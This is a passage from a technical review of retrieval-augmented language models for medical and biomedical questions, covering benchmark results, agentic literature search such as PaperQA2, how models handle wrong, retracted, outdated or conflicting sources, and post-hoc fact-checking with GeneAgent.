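GPT-4 answered about 84% of the questions correctly from memory in both MedQA and BioASQ, but retrieval lowered its score slightly on MedQA and raised it by eight points on BioASQ, so accuracy from memory can't predict the effect of retrieval by itself. On BioASQ, retrieval corrected at least 53% of GPT-4's wrong answers, far more than the 20% in the invented example, so the break-even point was much higher. On MMLU-Med, retrieval changed at least 2.5% of the right answers to wrong ones. If it also corrected 20% of the wrong answers there, it changed 4.8%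 of the right answers to wrong ones.

The likely reason for the difference is that PubMed contains the text behind the research questions. PubMedQA's questions are based on PubMed abstracts. Xiong and colleagues removed those abstracts from the test, but the search could still find them. Exam questions often have no single passage that answers them.

Retrieving from the wrong collection can lower accuracy considerably. When GPT-3.5 answered the BioASQ questions with passages that BM25 found in PubMed, its accuracy rose from 74% to 89%. With passages that BM25 found in StatPearls, it fell to 60%. StatPearls is a respectable source for clinicians, but a poor source for the results of particular studies.

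### The pooled estimate

A 2025 meta-analysis in the medical-informatics journal *JAMIA* combined studies that compared a model with and without retrieval on clinical tasks. The pooled odds ratio was 1.35 in favour of retrieval (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.53). At that ratio, a model that is right 60% of the time would improve to about 67%, and one that is right 90% of the time would improve to about 92%.

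These conversions assume that retrieval multiplies the odds by the same factor everywhere. MIRAGE gives good reason to doubt that, since retrieval raised GPT-4's accuracy on some question sets and lowered it on others. A pooled figure averages over the tasks and models that researchers chose to study, and they may tend to choose tasks where they expect retrieval to help.

Weak evaluation is also common in this field. In *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Zhao, Miao and colleagues reviewed 157 health-care studies published or posted between January 2024 and May 2026. In 89% of them, all testing took place offline, outside any clinical workflow. Only 30% evaluated the search separately, and 29% formally assessed safety. People rated the answers in 94 studies, but only 26 of those reported how well the raters agreed.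 The meta-analysis covered a different set of studies, but many of them probably have similar weaknesses.

### Why a larger test found little benefit

The finding by Nourbakhsh and colleagues that retrieval usually changed scores by no more than one or two points fits their seven open-ended question sets better than their three exam sets, where the smaller models lost more:

| Model | Exam accuracy from memory | With retrieval, lowest to highest of four collections |
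|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 75.7% | 68.6–72.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.8% | 77.3–80.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.3% | 79.7–81.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85.6% | 84.0–84.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 86.4% | 82.3–86.9% |

This conflicts with MedRAG less than it seems to. In both studies, retrieval did little for the best models on exam questions and often lowered their scores, but it clearly raised scores on BioASQ. All five models that Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested got their best BioASQ scores with passages from PubMed, and Llama 3.1 70B's ROUGE-L score rose from 21.9 to 29.0. MedRAG's average is higher largely because two of its five question sets ask about published research.

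The models also started from different levels. Llama 3.1 8B scored 83.8% on MedQA from memory in this study, about the same as GPT-4 in MIRAGE, which left few errors for retrieval to correct. But Kim and colleagues measured the same model at 67.2% on the same benchmark. The reason for this gap is unclear, so the exam results need some caution. Oddly, Llama 3.1 70B scored 91.7% on MedQA with passages from Yahoo Answers but 81.1% with passages from medical textbooks.

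The measured effect of retrieval also depends on how answers are scored. MIRAGE counts correct answers to multiple-choice questions, so each corrected answer adds one to the total. For the open-ended questions, Nourbakhsh and colleagues mainly used ROUGE-L, which measures shared wording. Suppose the reference answer about clopidogrel is "The effect wears off within days of the last dose". An answer with "hours" in place of "days" is wrong but scores 0.90, because nine of the ten words match. "Platelets need several days to recover" is right but scores 0.13. Retrieval could therefore correct many facts without changing ROUGE-L scores much.

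The prompts differed as well. In MedRAG, Xiong and colleagues gave their models 32 passages and asked them to reason step by step. Accuracy kept rising with the number of passages. Nourbakhsh and colleagues gave their models five passages and limited answers to 300 tokens. Adding more than five passages barely changed ROUGE-L, and Mistral 7B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions declined with more than three.

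The effect of model size on the benefit is also unclear. *MRAG* (2026), a benchmark in English and Chinese, reports gains on all its tasks, with larger models benefiting more, but in MIRAGE, GPT-3.5 gained more than GPT-4. Both results are possible because a larger model may be better at using a passage (a higher r) but has fewer wrong answers to correct (a higher a). Which effect is stronger depends on how hard the questions are.

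### The same questions with good and bad passages

Nourbakhsh and colleagues also ran a smaller test that bears directly on the first premise. They selected 100 PubMedQA questions for which every search method had returned enough information to answer, in the judgment of a language model. They then mixed 20 unrelated documents in with the good passages. These are the results with BM25:

| Model | From memory | With sufficient passages | With 20 unrelated documents added |
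|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41% | 66% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 58% | 30% |
| Mistral 7B | 46% | 51% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41% | 38% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 38% | 35% | 25% |

The two Llama models did much better with the right information, so many of their errors probably came from not having it. The good passages corrected at least 42% of the 70B model's wrong answers. With the unrelated documents in the prompt, the same model got wrong at least 37% of the questions it had answered correctly from memory. The answer to each question is "yes", "no" or "maybe", so random guessing would score about 33%, and all five models scored below that in the last column.

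The Qwen models did not improve even with passages the judge rated sufficient. If the judge was right, missing information can't explain the remaining errors. With only 100 questions, the models' three-point declines could easily be chance, but a benefit as large as Llama's would have been hard to miss.

Unrelated documents don't always lower accuracy this much. In MIRAGE, the older model Mixtral's accuracy on PubMedQA rose from 35% to 68% with 32 passages in its prompt, many of them presumably irrelevant. Step-by-step reasoning may have helped it find the useful ones.

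### Questions that memory cannot answer

Retrieval helps most when the model could not have learned the answer. One example is the recommended dose of a drug that regulators approved after the model's training ended. The model might guess from similar drugs, but it would rarely be right. If its accuracy from memory is 5%, even the modest values of r and m in the invented example give a gain of almost 19 points. The actual gain could be much larger, because the official label states the dose and a search only has to find that one document.

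Researchers have built tests with this property from obscure details in scientific papers. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes one of them, LitQA2, a set of 248 multiple-choice questions that experts wrote about minor findings in very recent papers. Each answer had to be in the body of the paper, not the abstract, and ideally nowhere else in the literature. The team discarded any question that a person or an existing AI system could answer from another source.

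Retrieval greatly raises accuracy on questions about the content of papers. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), several models scored much higher on LitQA2 with a search tool than without one. However, the tool's collection included every paper the questions were about, which made the search easier than it would be across the whole literature. The *EMBL AI Librarian* test found a similarly large gain for GPT-5.4 on questions about the full text of papers, but not on questions that required a database.

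### How PaperQA2 searches

The search tool in the Code World Model tests was PaperQA2, which FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation, developed alongside LitQA2. PaperQA2 is an example of agentic search. A language model acts as the agent and chooses among four tools:

1. **Paper search.** The agent turns the question into keywords and searches for papers. Software extracts the text of the papers and splits it into passages.
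2. **Gather evidence.** The system ranks the passages by comparing their vectors with the question's and keeps the top 30. A language model then reads each one, summarises what it contributes to the question and scores its relevance.
3. **Citation traversal.** The system looks for more papers among those that cite the relevant ones or that the relevant ones cite, as a scientist might do.
4. **Generate answer.** The best summaries go into a prompt, and a language model writes the answer from them.

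The agent can look at what a tool returned and go back to an earlier tool. For example, if a search for a protein's full name finds little, the agent can search for the gene symbol.

Skarlinski and colleagues compared PaperQA2 with nine people who had or were pursuing a doctorate in biology or a related science. The participants had about a week, could use any online tool, and earned $3 to $12 per question, depending on performance. They and PaperQA2 could both answer that there was not enough information.

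Out of every 100 questions, PaperQA2 got 66 right and about 12 wrong, and it declined the rest. The people got 68 right and 24 wrong. The "superhuman" in the paper's title therefore refers to precision, the share of attempted answers that were right, which was 85% for PaperQA2 and 74% for the people. PaperQA2 was better at declining to answer when it had not found the answer, which may be more useful to a researcher than a few extra right answers.

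FutureHouse had used LitQA2 to improve the system, which could have inflated its score. To check, the team wrote 101 more questions after most of the engineering work and found no significant difference in accuracy.

Skarlinski and colleagues also removed parts of PaperQA2 to see which ones mattered. A version that always searched once, gathered evidence once and then answered was significantly less accurate. They attribute the difference to the full agent's ability to change its keywords after seeing how many relevant papers it has found. But the best runs averaged only 1.26 searches per question, so the agent usually searched once and benefited from being able to search again when the first search went badly.

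Removing the summarising step also lowered accuracy significantly, but accuracy was even lower when GPT-3.5 or Llama 3 70B wrote the summaries. Summarising does the same job as the evidence filter in the Yale study, and it seems to help only if the model doing it is good enough at reading comprehension.

Skarlinski and colleagues also used PaperQA2 to write articles on 240 human genes. Experts judged 375 statements from these and the matching Wikipedia articles, without knowing whether each statement came from PaperQA2 or Wikipedia. The cited source did not support 13.5% of PaperQA2's statements, compared with 24.9% of Wikipedia's. About half of PaperQA2's unsupported statements involved faulty reasoning, such as a conclusion that went further than the source. Most of the others probably had support in a different source that the article also cited.

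### Whether repeated search is enough

Repeated search can correct a badly chosen first query. It helps less when the model finds the right paper but can't locate or read the relevant part, or when the answer depends on combining many studies.

LABBench2, the benchmark by Laurent and colleagues that includes the database questions described earlier, shows where current systems still fail. Its literature questions have no answer options, which makes guessing harder than in LitQA2. Most models on its leaderboard could search the web and run code. The last update was in March 2026, according to Edison Scientific's *Edison Advances*, so newer models are missing. These are the best scores that Laurent and colleagues list for questions where the model has to find the source itself:

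| Where the answer is | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|
| A clinical trial record | 93% | GPT-5.2 Pro |
| The text of a paper | 85% | GPT-5.2 Pro |
| A table in a paper | 70% | GPT-5.2 Pro |
| A figure in a paper | 43% | GPT-5.2 |
| A paper's supplementary files | 37% | GPT-5.2 Pro |

The score on questions about the text of papers appears to be reproducible. In a June 2026 rerun, GPT-5.2 with tools answered 80% of them correctly, close to the 82% that Laurent and colleagues originally reported.

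Averaged over the whole benchmark, GPT-5.2 scored 35% without tools and 61% with them, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 35% and 52%. The runs with tools also used a high reasoning setting, so the tools may not account for all of the improvement.

The questions about figures come in three versions, which separate errors in finding a paper from errors in reading it. GPT-5.2 had the best score on all three. It answered 66% of the questions correctly when given the figure, 64% when given the whole paper, and 43% when it had to find the paper. Having to find the paper therefore lowered its accuracy by about 21 points. But GPT-5.2 also got a third of the questions wrong when given the figure, and better searching would not fix those errors.

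Supplementary files are difficult partly because they come in many formats, including spreadsheets, PDFs and images. Laurent and colleagues suggest that this variety explains most of the gap between supplementary files and the main text.

PaperQA2 could read only text. *Introducing PaperQA3* (White, Braza and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor, which can also look at figures and tables. One example is a question about how much the protein-structure program AlphaFold2 depends on a particular component. The answer appears in a figure in the AlphaFold2 paper but not in the text, so a text-only search would miss it even if it found the paper.

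PaperQA3 lets its agent decide which figures to open, because showing the model every figure from every candidate paper can confuse it with irrelevant ones. The agent also has more freedom than in PaperQA2 to inspect documents and choose when to stop. White and colleagues report accuracy gains of 15% to 45% over PaperQA2 on four parts of LABBench2. A more expensive setting adds about seven points and puts the system ahead of GPT-5.2 Pro. Edison Scientific sells PaperQA3 and built the benchmark, so an outside test would be more convincing.

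White and colleagues also warn that web search can make these tests easier than they should be. Many benchmark questions and discussions of them are online, so the more an agent searches, the more likely it is to find an answer there without opening the paper.

Princeton University's *SciConBench* tests whether an agent can reach a conclusion from the underlying studies instead of looking it up. Its more than 9,000 questions come from Cochrane systematic reviews, which collect and weigh all the studies on a medical question. The agent can search the web and read papers, but software blocks the review itself and any page that reveals its conclusions. This task is closer to what a doctor or researcher would want from an agent than finding one sentence in one paper.

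To score an answer, the system splits both the agent's conclusion and the reviewers' conclusion into separate facts and compares them. The best agent in the original test had an F1 of only 0.337. An agent could lose marks for a true fact that the reviewers left out, so a low score doesn't mean that most of what it wrote was false. But Princeton University reports that a high proportion of the agents' conclusions contain at least one fact that contradicts the review.

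More searching can make answers less reliable. In the PwC audit, the cited pages supported a smaller share of the agents' claims when the agents could search more often.

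## Sources that are wrong, retracted, outdated or in conflict

The second premise of the argument for retrieval is that the literature contains the correct information. The table lists four ways this premise can be false, with hypothetical examples about clopidogrel.

| Problem | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| False passage | A web page gives the usual daily dose as 750 mg instead of 75 mg | Other sources on the same point |
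| Retracted paper | A journal withdraws a trial because the data were unreliable | The retraction notice |
| Replaced guidance | A guideline recommends a year of treatment, and its next edition recommends six months | The newer edition |
| Disagreement | One sound trial finds that genetic testing helps, and another finds no benefit | The other trial, and a comparison of their methods |

Ranking by similarity detects none of these problems. If someone asks for the usual daily dose of clopidogrel, BM25 gives a page that wrongly lists 750 mg the same score as an otherwise identical page that lists 75 mg, because neither number is in the question. A retraction doesn't change the wording of an abstract, so the abstract's vector stays the same. Old and new editions of a guideline share most of their vocabulary, so they tend to score similarly. BM25 and MedCPT compare each passage only with the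 question, so they can't detect when passages disagree.

Favoring highly cited papers, as OpenScholar does, could lead a system to retrieve more outdated or retracted sources. An old guideline has had more time to collect citations than its replacement, and some retracted papers have thousands.

Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025), in *Contradictions in Context*, tried to measure disagreement between abstracts directly. They took questions about 1,476 medicines from Australian patient leaflets and retrieved PubMed abstracts published between 1975 and 2025. Their software pairs sentences with similar meanings from two abstracts, and a classifier estimates the probability that one sentence contradicts the other. The highest probability is the two abstracts' contradiction score, which can help identify conflicts but doesn't show which abstract is right. Five models gave less accurate and less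 consistent answers when very similar abstracts contradicted each other.

### When a passage contradicts the model's memory

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested whether models that know the right answer reject a document with a wrong one. They used six models that are now out of date and wrote 1,294 questions in six subjects, including 249 about drug doses from UpToDate. Each model answered from memory, then again with a document that contained the answer. The researchers altered the answer in the document to varying degrees. For doses, they multiplied the true figure by ten factors, from 0.1 to 10.

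One question asks for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, which is 30 mg according to the reference. GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document and 30 mg with the correct one. It answered 45 mg when the document gave that dose, but 20 mg when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg.

Across all six subjects, models were less likely to adopt a figure the further it was from their own answer. They were more likely to adopt it when they had given their own answer a low probability. This is reassuring about tenfold errors, but models are more likely to adopt smaller errors, such as a dose that is 50% too high.

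| Model (2024) | Adopted a wrong passage when memory was right | Adopted a right passage when memory was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49% | 86% |
| Llama 3 | 53% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 84% |

Both columns matter, because a model could get a perfect 0% in the first by ignoring every passage. Together they allow a rough estimate of how many wrong passages a system can tolerate. Let a again be accuracy from memory, and let w be the share of passages that are wrong. GPT-4o lost 67% of its right answers when the passage was wrong (61% to the passage's error and the rest to some third answer), so:

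change in accuracy = (1 − a)(1 − w) × 0.90 − a × w × 0.67

If a is 80%, the change is zero when w is about 25%. For Claude Opus, which kept more of its correct answers, the change is zero when w is about 35%. The calculation assumes that wrong passages are equally common for easy and hard questions, and that a correct passage never turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

*ClashEval* used altered documents. Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025), in *HealthContradict*, used real web pages instead. Their benchmark has 920 pairs of pages, covering 81 yes/no health questions, in which one page supports the correct answer and the other contradicts it. Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, ran the same test on six small open-weight models. These are the shares of correct answers:

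| In the prompt | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1-mini | Average of six small models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No page | 77.5% | 80.2% | 82.4% |
| Correct page | 97.5% | 95.5% | 91.6% |
| Incorrect page | 64.5% | 42.3% | 42.5% |
| Correct page, then incorrect | 94.5% | 83.3% | 82.5% |
| Incorrect page, then correct | 81.1% | 78.8% | 71.4% |

The prompts told the models to answer from the pages provided, so some of the damage in the third row comes from the models following this instruction. Many retrieval systems give the same instruction, though.

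The last two rows differ only in the order of the pages. Reversing that order changed 11% to 25% of the small models' answers, depending on the model. An ordinary retrieval system ranks pages by their similarity to the question, so a wrong page could determine the answer because its wording matches the question better.

The models' confidence was little help in identifying wrong answers. With only the incorrect page in the prompt, the small models' average calibration error rose to 46 points, from 6 points with only the correct page. Han and colleagues then trained a detector to find confidently wrong answers. It picked out the safer answers much better than confidence did, but only when they trained it on the same arrangement of pages as in the test. A detector trained on other arrangements did worse than confidence, and in real use there is no way to tell which arrangement a prompt contains.

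Newer models are still easy to mislead. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, added one misleading sentence to each of 8,627 multiple-choice questions. When the sentence was a made-up clinical claim supporting a wrong option, GPT-5.4 chose that option 21% of the time. When the sentence merely asserted that the option was correct, the figure was 49%. Attributing the assertion to an authority, which is how retrieved papers and guidelines also read, raised the rate of wrong choices by 71 percentage points. Attributing it to a patient raised the rate by only 4 points.

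In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) replaced the treatment in real trial reports with nonsense words, unrelated drugs, household objects or poisons. Nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly accepted the results. Even when the prompt encouraged scepticism, no model chose "uncertain" much more often than it did for the genuine trials. One model's response suggested that a "SIM card" might be some kind of flat, absorbable material. However, the models were asked what the given studies showed, so a model that correctly reported a fake trial's result did answer the question, but without the warning a doctor would add.

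### Retracted papers

Thelwall, Lehtisaari and Katsirea (2025), in *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?*, asked GPT-4o-mini to assess the quality of 217 papers that journals had retracted or that had attracted serious criticism. They made the request 30 times for each paper. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and the model gave 190 of the 217 papers relatively high scores.

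That prompt did not ask about retractions, so the model might have known about them without mentioning them. In a follow-up, *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked three open-weight models directly, with no web access. The test covered 161 retracted papers that had received a lot of public attention, which should have made them easy to recognise. The models wrongly described 82% to 88% of them as not retracted. When they did identify a retraction, the reason they gave was usually wrong. False alarms were rare, at about one in 900 answers about sound papers.

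The control group happened to include three papers with "RETRACTED:" at the start of the title, and the models identified the retraction in eight of nine answers. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a plain label in the passage may be enough for a model to identify a retraction it would otherwise miss.

Tools that search the live literature could read such labels, but many don't seem to use them. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested the free versions of nine tools in mid-2025 with 15 retracted papers, 13 of them medical. For each paper, they asked for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, and asked whether it had been retracted and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, getting all five answers right for eight papers. The three tools designed for research, SciSpace, ScienceOS and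 Consensus, didn't get all five right for any paper.

Requiring five right answers is strict, since a tool that was right 88% of the time on each question would get all five right for only about half the papers. A more practical measure is how often a retracted paper appeared in the overview or article list without a warning. This happened for two of the 15 papers with Microsoft Copilot, three with ChatGPT 5, six with Claude and eight with SciSpace. Labenbacher and colleagues suspect that the research tools rely on fixed databases that their makers don't update often enough.

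*AI misuse of retracted literature*, a study of stem-cell research, tested chatbots with questions based on 93 retracted papers. ChatGPT-4o relied on retracted work in 74 answers, Grok 3 in 53 and DeepSeek in one. But ChatGPT was also the best at identifying the paper behind a question, so DeepSeek may have had a low count because it couldn't find the retracted papers rather than because it was careful.

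The data needed to identify retracted papers are free. PubMed gives these papers the publication type "Retracted Publication" and links them to the retraction notice. Crossref, which registers DOIs, distributes the Retraction Watch database. This database also covers journals outside PubMed. A retrieval system could look up the PubMed number or DOI of each passage's source paper in both, then remove the passage or attach a warning. It would have to repeat the check regularly, or whenever it answers a question, because a journal can retract a paper years after the system indexed it.

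Removing every retracted paper is not always best. A paper retracted for plagiarism may contain valid information, as a commentator points out in The Scientist's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*. One of the 15 papers in the test of live tools was the 2013 PREDIMED trial of the Mediterranean diet. The researchers withdrew it in 2018 over flaws in how some participants were assigned to diets, and published a new analysis with much the same result. Labenbacher and colleagues recommend that research tools exclude or clearly flag retracted papers, and that general chatbots state the retraction, since people may have good reasons to ask about them.

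A retraction lookup also misses the indirect effects of a retracted trial. Reviews that included the trial usually stay in the index unmarked, and the trial's claims may remain in the model's weights.

### Outdated guidance

Guidelines are not retracted when a new edition comes out, even if their recommendations change. In 2025, for example, the European Association of Urology removed its recommendations for the drug sacituzumab govitecan after the drug lost its US approval for cancers of the urinary tract. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this case to show how a model with old knowledge could recommend a treatment that the guideline no longer supports. A model that retrieved the previous edition could make the same error while citing that edition accurately.

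Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, measured how often models choose superseded advice. They linked successive guidelines from the same organisation on the same topic and wrote 721 questions about what had changed. The options included the current recommendation, the old one and two plausible recommendations that appeared in neither edition. Answering from memory, GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time, the old one 15% and the other two 3% between them, so most of its wrong choices were outdated recommendations.

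Accuracy declined steadily as guidelines became more recent, rather than dropping suddenly at the date when a model's training data ended. Guan and colleagues suggest that new recommendations appear less often in training text, even when they predate the cutoff. So a model may give outdated advice on a change made well before that date.

In a separate comparison, search did not consistently improve accuracy on current guidance. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 79.7% to 85.3% with one set of search tools and fell to 76.6% with another, while GPT-4.1's changed by about one point in either direction. In one failure the team examined, the system had found the right guideline, but a web search added other documents and the model answered wrongly. The questions named the year of the guideline, which most people asking for medical advice wouldn't do.

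Sorting sources by date only partly solves the problem, because it would favour a weak new study over a sound older trial that nobody has improved on. Links between editions, like those that Guan and colleagues built, are more precise because they let a system drop a guideline only when the same organisation has replaced it. Even the latest edition can lag behind the evidence, because several years may pass between revisions (*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, 2026). It may also be wrong for the reader's country if different drugs or diagnostic thresholds apply there.

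### Sound studies that disagree

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts*, tested eight models on 3,602 questions, each with two to four PubMed abstracts, and sorted the questions by how the abstracts relate to each other. The table shows how often two of the models reached the same main conclusion as the reference answer. The models were told which kind of evidence they had and how to handle it.

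| Evidence | Expected answer | GPT-6.1 Terra | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings agree | Combine them | 96% | 92% |
| Findings differ because the conditions differ | Give the result for the conditions in the question | 93% | 93% |
| Findings conflict and the abstracts don't explain why | Choose the better-supported conclusion and mention the other | 19% | 34% |
| No abstract answers the question | Say so | 99.8% | 99.8% |

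The other six models scored between 4% and 13% on the real conflicts. Across all eight models, 69% of the failures were answers that didn't commit to a conclusion, and under 2% came from misreading the abstracts.

The models are probably better than these scores suggest. Some conflicts have no clear answer, and a careful scientist might also decline to choose. The reference answers are also questionable. One links a variant of the MTHFR gene to a higher risk of bowel cancer. Gemini concluded that the risk was lower, citing a meta-analysis among the abstracts, and was marked wrong, although a meta-analysis is normally stronger evidence than a single study. The software that proposed the reference answers gave original studies a slightly higher starting weight than reviews (0.65 against 0.62), though human reviewers then checked its proposals. GPT-6.1 Terra also ran with its reasoning turned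 off, and Gemini ran with very little.

Language models also have difficulty judging evidence. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025), GPT-5 correctly classified the quality of the evidence in systematic reviews only 39% of the time, and it tended to understate uncertainty and conflict. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026), a study of 22 open-weight models, the strength of the evidence for a claim could be read from the models' internal activity but not from the grades they stated, which suggests that the models may encode this information without using it.

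### Weighing two trials

Suppose someone asks whether velorin, an invented herbal extract, prevents nausea after surgery, and the search returns two invented trials:

| | Small trial | Large trial |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 60 | 2,000 |
| Did patients know what they were taking? | Yes | No |
| Nausea with velorin | 6 of 30 (20%) | 240 of 1,000 (24%) |
| Nausea without velorin | 15 of 30 (50%) | 250 of 1,000 (25%) |
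| Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | 0.40 (0.18 to 0.89) | 0.96 (0.82 to 1.12) |

The small trial has the title "Velorin prevents nausea after surgery", which closely matches the question, so it ranks first. A model that repeats the first result might write:

> Yes. Velorin reduces the risk of nausea after surgery by 60%.

The source exists and supports the sentence, so this answer would pass a citation check. A hedged answer might describe the evidence as mixed, which is true but gives the trials equal weight.

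A meta-analysis would usually weight each trial by 1/SE², where SE is the standard error of the logarithm of the risk ratio:

SE² = 1/(cases with velorin) − 1/(patients with velorin) + 1/(cases without) − 1/(patients without)

This gives the small trial a weight of 6 and the large one a weight of 162, so the small trial contributes under 4% of the total. The combined risk ratio is 0.93, with a confidence interval of 0.80 to 1.08. The formula accounts only for chance. Patients in the small trial knew what they were taking and reported their own nausea, which is a reason to trust it even less than its weight implies. A better answer would be:

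> Velorin probably doesn't reduce nausea by much. In a trial of 2,000 patients who did not know what they were taking, 24% had nausea with velorin and 25% without it. A trial of 60 patients found a large benefit, but those patients knew what they were taking, which can affect how people report nausea. A small benefit is still possible.

When trials conflict, a model needs each trial's size and design as well as its result. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025) prompts models to extract these details and gives them a standard ranking that puts systematic reviews of trials above single trials, and single trials above case series. But if a retrieval system splits abstracts into short passages, the passage it returns may not include the trial's size and design.

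## Checking each claim after the answer is written

Most of the systems described so far search before the model writes its answer and use the question as the query. A system can also search afterwards, to check what the model wrote. The usual procedure is:

1. The model writes a draft, with or without retrieved passages.
2. A model splits the draft into claims, each of which can be true or false by itself.
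3. The system searches for evidence on each claim.
4. A model compares each claim with the evidence and marks it as supported or refuted.
5. The model rewrites the draft to correct the refuted claims.

Checking claims after the answer is written lets the system run searches that are more specific than the question. For the clopidogrel reply, it could look up the claim that the drug's effect wears off within hours and find that this takes days.

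Checking covers only the claims in the draft, so it misses omissions. The reply never mentions bleeding, so there is no claim about bleeding to look up. OpenScholar's feedback loop partly avoids this problem by having the model comment on what its draft lacks, but those comments can also miss gaps.

### GeneAgent

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *GeneAgent*, applied this procedure to the gene-set task of Hu and colleagues, in which a model names the shared function of a list of genes. Their system runs on the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and has four stages:

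1. **Generation.** GPT-4 proposes a name for the shared function and writes an explanation.
2. **Self-verification.** GPT-4 turns the name into claims, such as that six listed genes take part in a certain kind of growth signalling. The system looks up the genes in databases, and GPT-4 marks each claim as supported, partially supported or refuted.
3. **Modification.** GPT-4 keeps or changes the name and adjusts the explanation to match. The system then verifies the claims in the explanation and checks the name again.
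4. **Summarization.** GPT-4 uses the second round of verdicts to write the final name and explanation.

GeneAgent can query 18 databases. Twelve of them, including the Gene Ontology, are available through two enrichment-analysis tools, g:Profiler and Enrichr. The others include NCBI's gene database, PubMed, and collections on protein interactions and disease genes.

GeneAgent mostly uses the two enrichment tools to check names, so in effect it compares GPT-4's suggestion with the result of the standard method. This comparison may not help much with gene sets that match nothing in the databases.

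The test sets came from sources that GeneAgent can search, so it could have looked up some of the answers. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues removed g:Profiler when testing gene sets from the Gene Ontology, and removed the MSigDB Hallmark collection from Enrichr when testing sets from MSigDB. Some hints may have remained, because NCBI's records for individual genes also list Gene Ontology terms.

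The team used MedCPT to measure how similar the generated names were to the curated ones, with 1 as a perfect match. GPT-4 without verification used the same prompt:

| Source of the gene sets | Number of sets | GPT-4 | GeneAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene Ontology | 1,000 | 0.689 | 0.705 |
| NeST (groups of cancer proteins) | 50 | 0.708 | 0.761 |
| MSigDB | 56 | 0.722 | 0.736 |

The average improvement across all 1,106 sets was small, at under 0.02, but it was clearer among the best names. The number of names with a similarity above 0.9 rose from 104 to 170, and perfect matches rose from 3 to 15. Many of the less similar names were too broad. Among Gene Ontology sets with a similarity between 0.7 and 0.9, about three-quarters of GeneAgent's names were closer to a broader category than to the curated name.

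GeneAgent generated 15,903 claims in these tests. It labeled 84% supported, 1% partially supported and 8% refuted, and gave no clear verdict on the other 7%. It then revised its output for 703 of the gene sets. Some of those revisions may have improved only the explanation, which the similarity scores don't measure.

GPT-4 made the verdicts itself, so the 84% does not measure how many claims were true. Annotators reviewed 132 claims from ten NeST gene sets and found 92% of the verdicts correct. However, they judged each verdict against the evidence GeneAgent had retrieved, so "refuted" could count as correct for a true claim if the database had no record of the gene's role.

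Wang and colleagues found that GeneAgent rejected some accurate names because the databases covered too little, and accepted some poor names after checking them against an unsuitable database.

### True claims in a wrong explanation

Even if every verdict is right, the explanation as a whole may be wrong. Consider this account of how statins work:

> Statins raise the level of PCSK9. PCSK9 makes liver cells destroy their LDL receptors. LDL cholesterol in the blood falls.

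Each sentence is true of people who take statins, and a checker that looked them up separately would pass all three. But their order implies that the rise in PCSK9 causes the fall in LDL, when it actually makes the fall smaller.

In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) tested checkers on this kind of error, using stories instead of biology. They took 1,303 correct summaries of books and television episodes and had a model retell the events in a different order, which changed the apparent causes of events. They measured how well each checker could tell the correct summaries from the altered ones, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. FactScore, which splits a text into small facts and checks each one, scored 50. GPT-4o-mini scored 64 when it compared the whole summary with the source.

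In gene-set analysis, a model can also describe a few genes correctly and draw the wrong conclusion about the rest. In *PathGround*, Ye (2026) gave 229 lists of genes to GPT-4.1 and asked which known pathways they belonged to. A pathway counted as supported if it contained at least three of the listed genes and those genes either made up a large enough share of the list or were unlikely to be there by chance. Of the pathways GPT-4.1 named, 97% existed, but only 71% were supported.

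One list contained 15 genes from the TCA cycle, a series of reactions that cells use to extract energy, and a few immune genes. GPT-4.1 named "Interferon Signaling" as one of the pathways, although only two of the listed genes belong to it. A claim that either gene takes part in interferon signalling would be true, but the pathway does not describe the list well. GPT-4.1's wording did not help identify such errors, because it described unsupported pathways as cautiously as supported ones.

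In its weakest result on a set of mouse tumour genes, GeneAgent chose the name "Cytosolic ribosome", which covered only 13 of the 49 genes and left out those for mitochondrial ribosomes. To catch this, a checker would have to compare the name with the whole list as well as verify the explanation's claims about each gene.

### Atomic fact-checking of medical answers

Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, tested the procedure on answers about cancer treatment. An "atomic fact" is the smallest statement that someone can verify on its own, such as "Trastuzumab is indicated for HER2-positive breast cancer".

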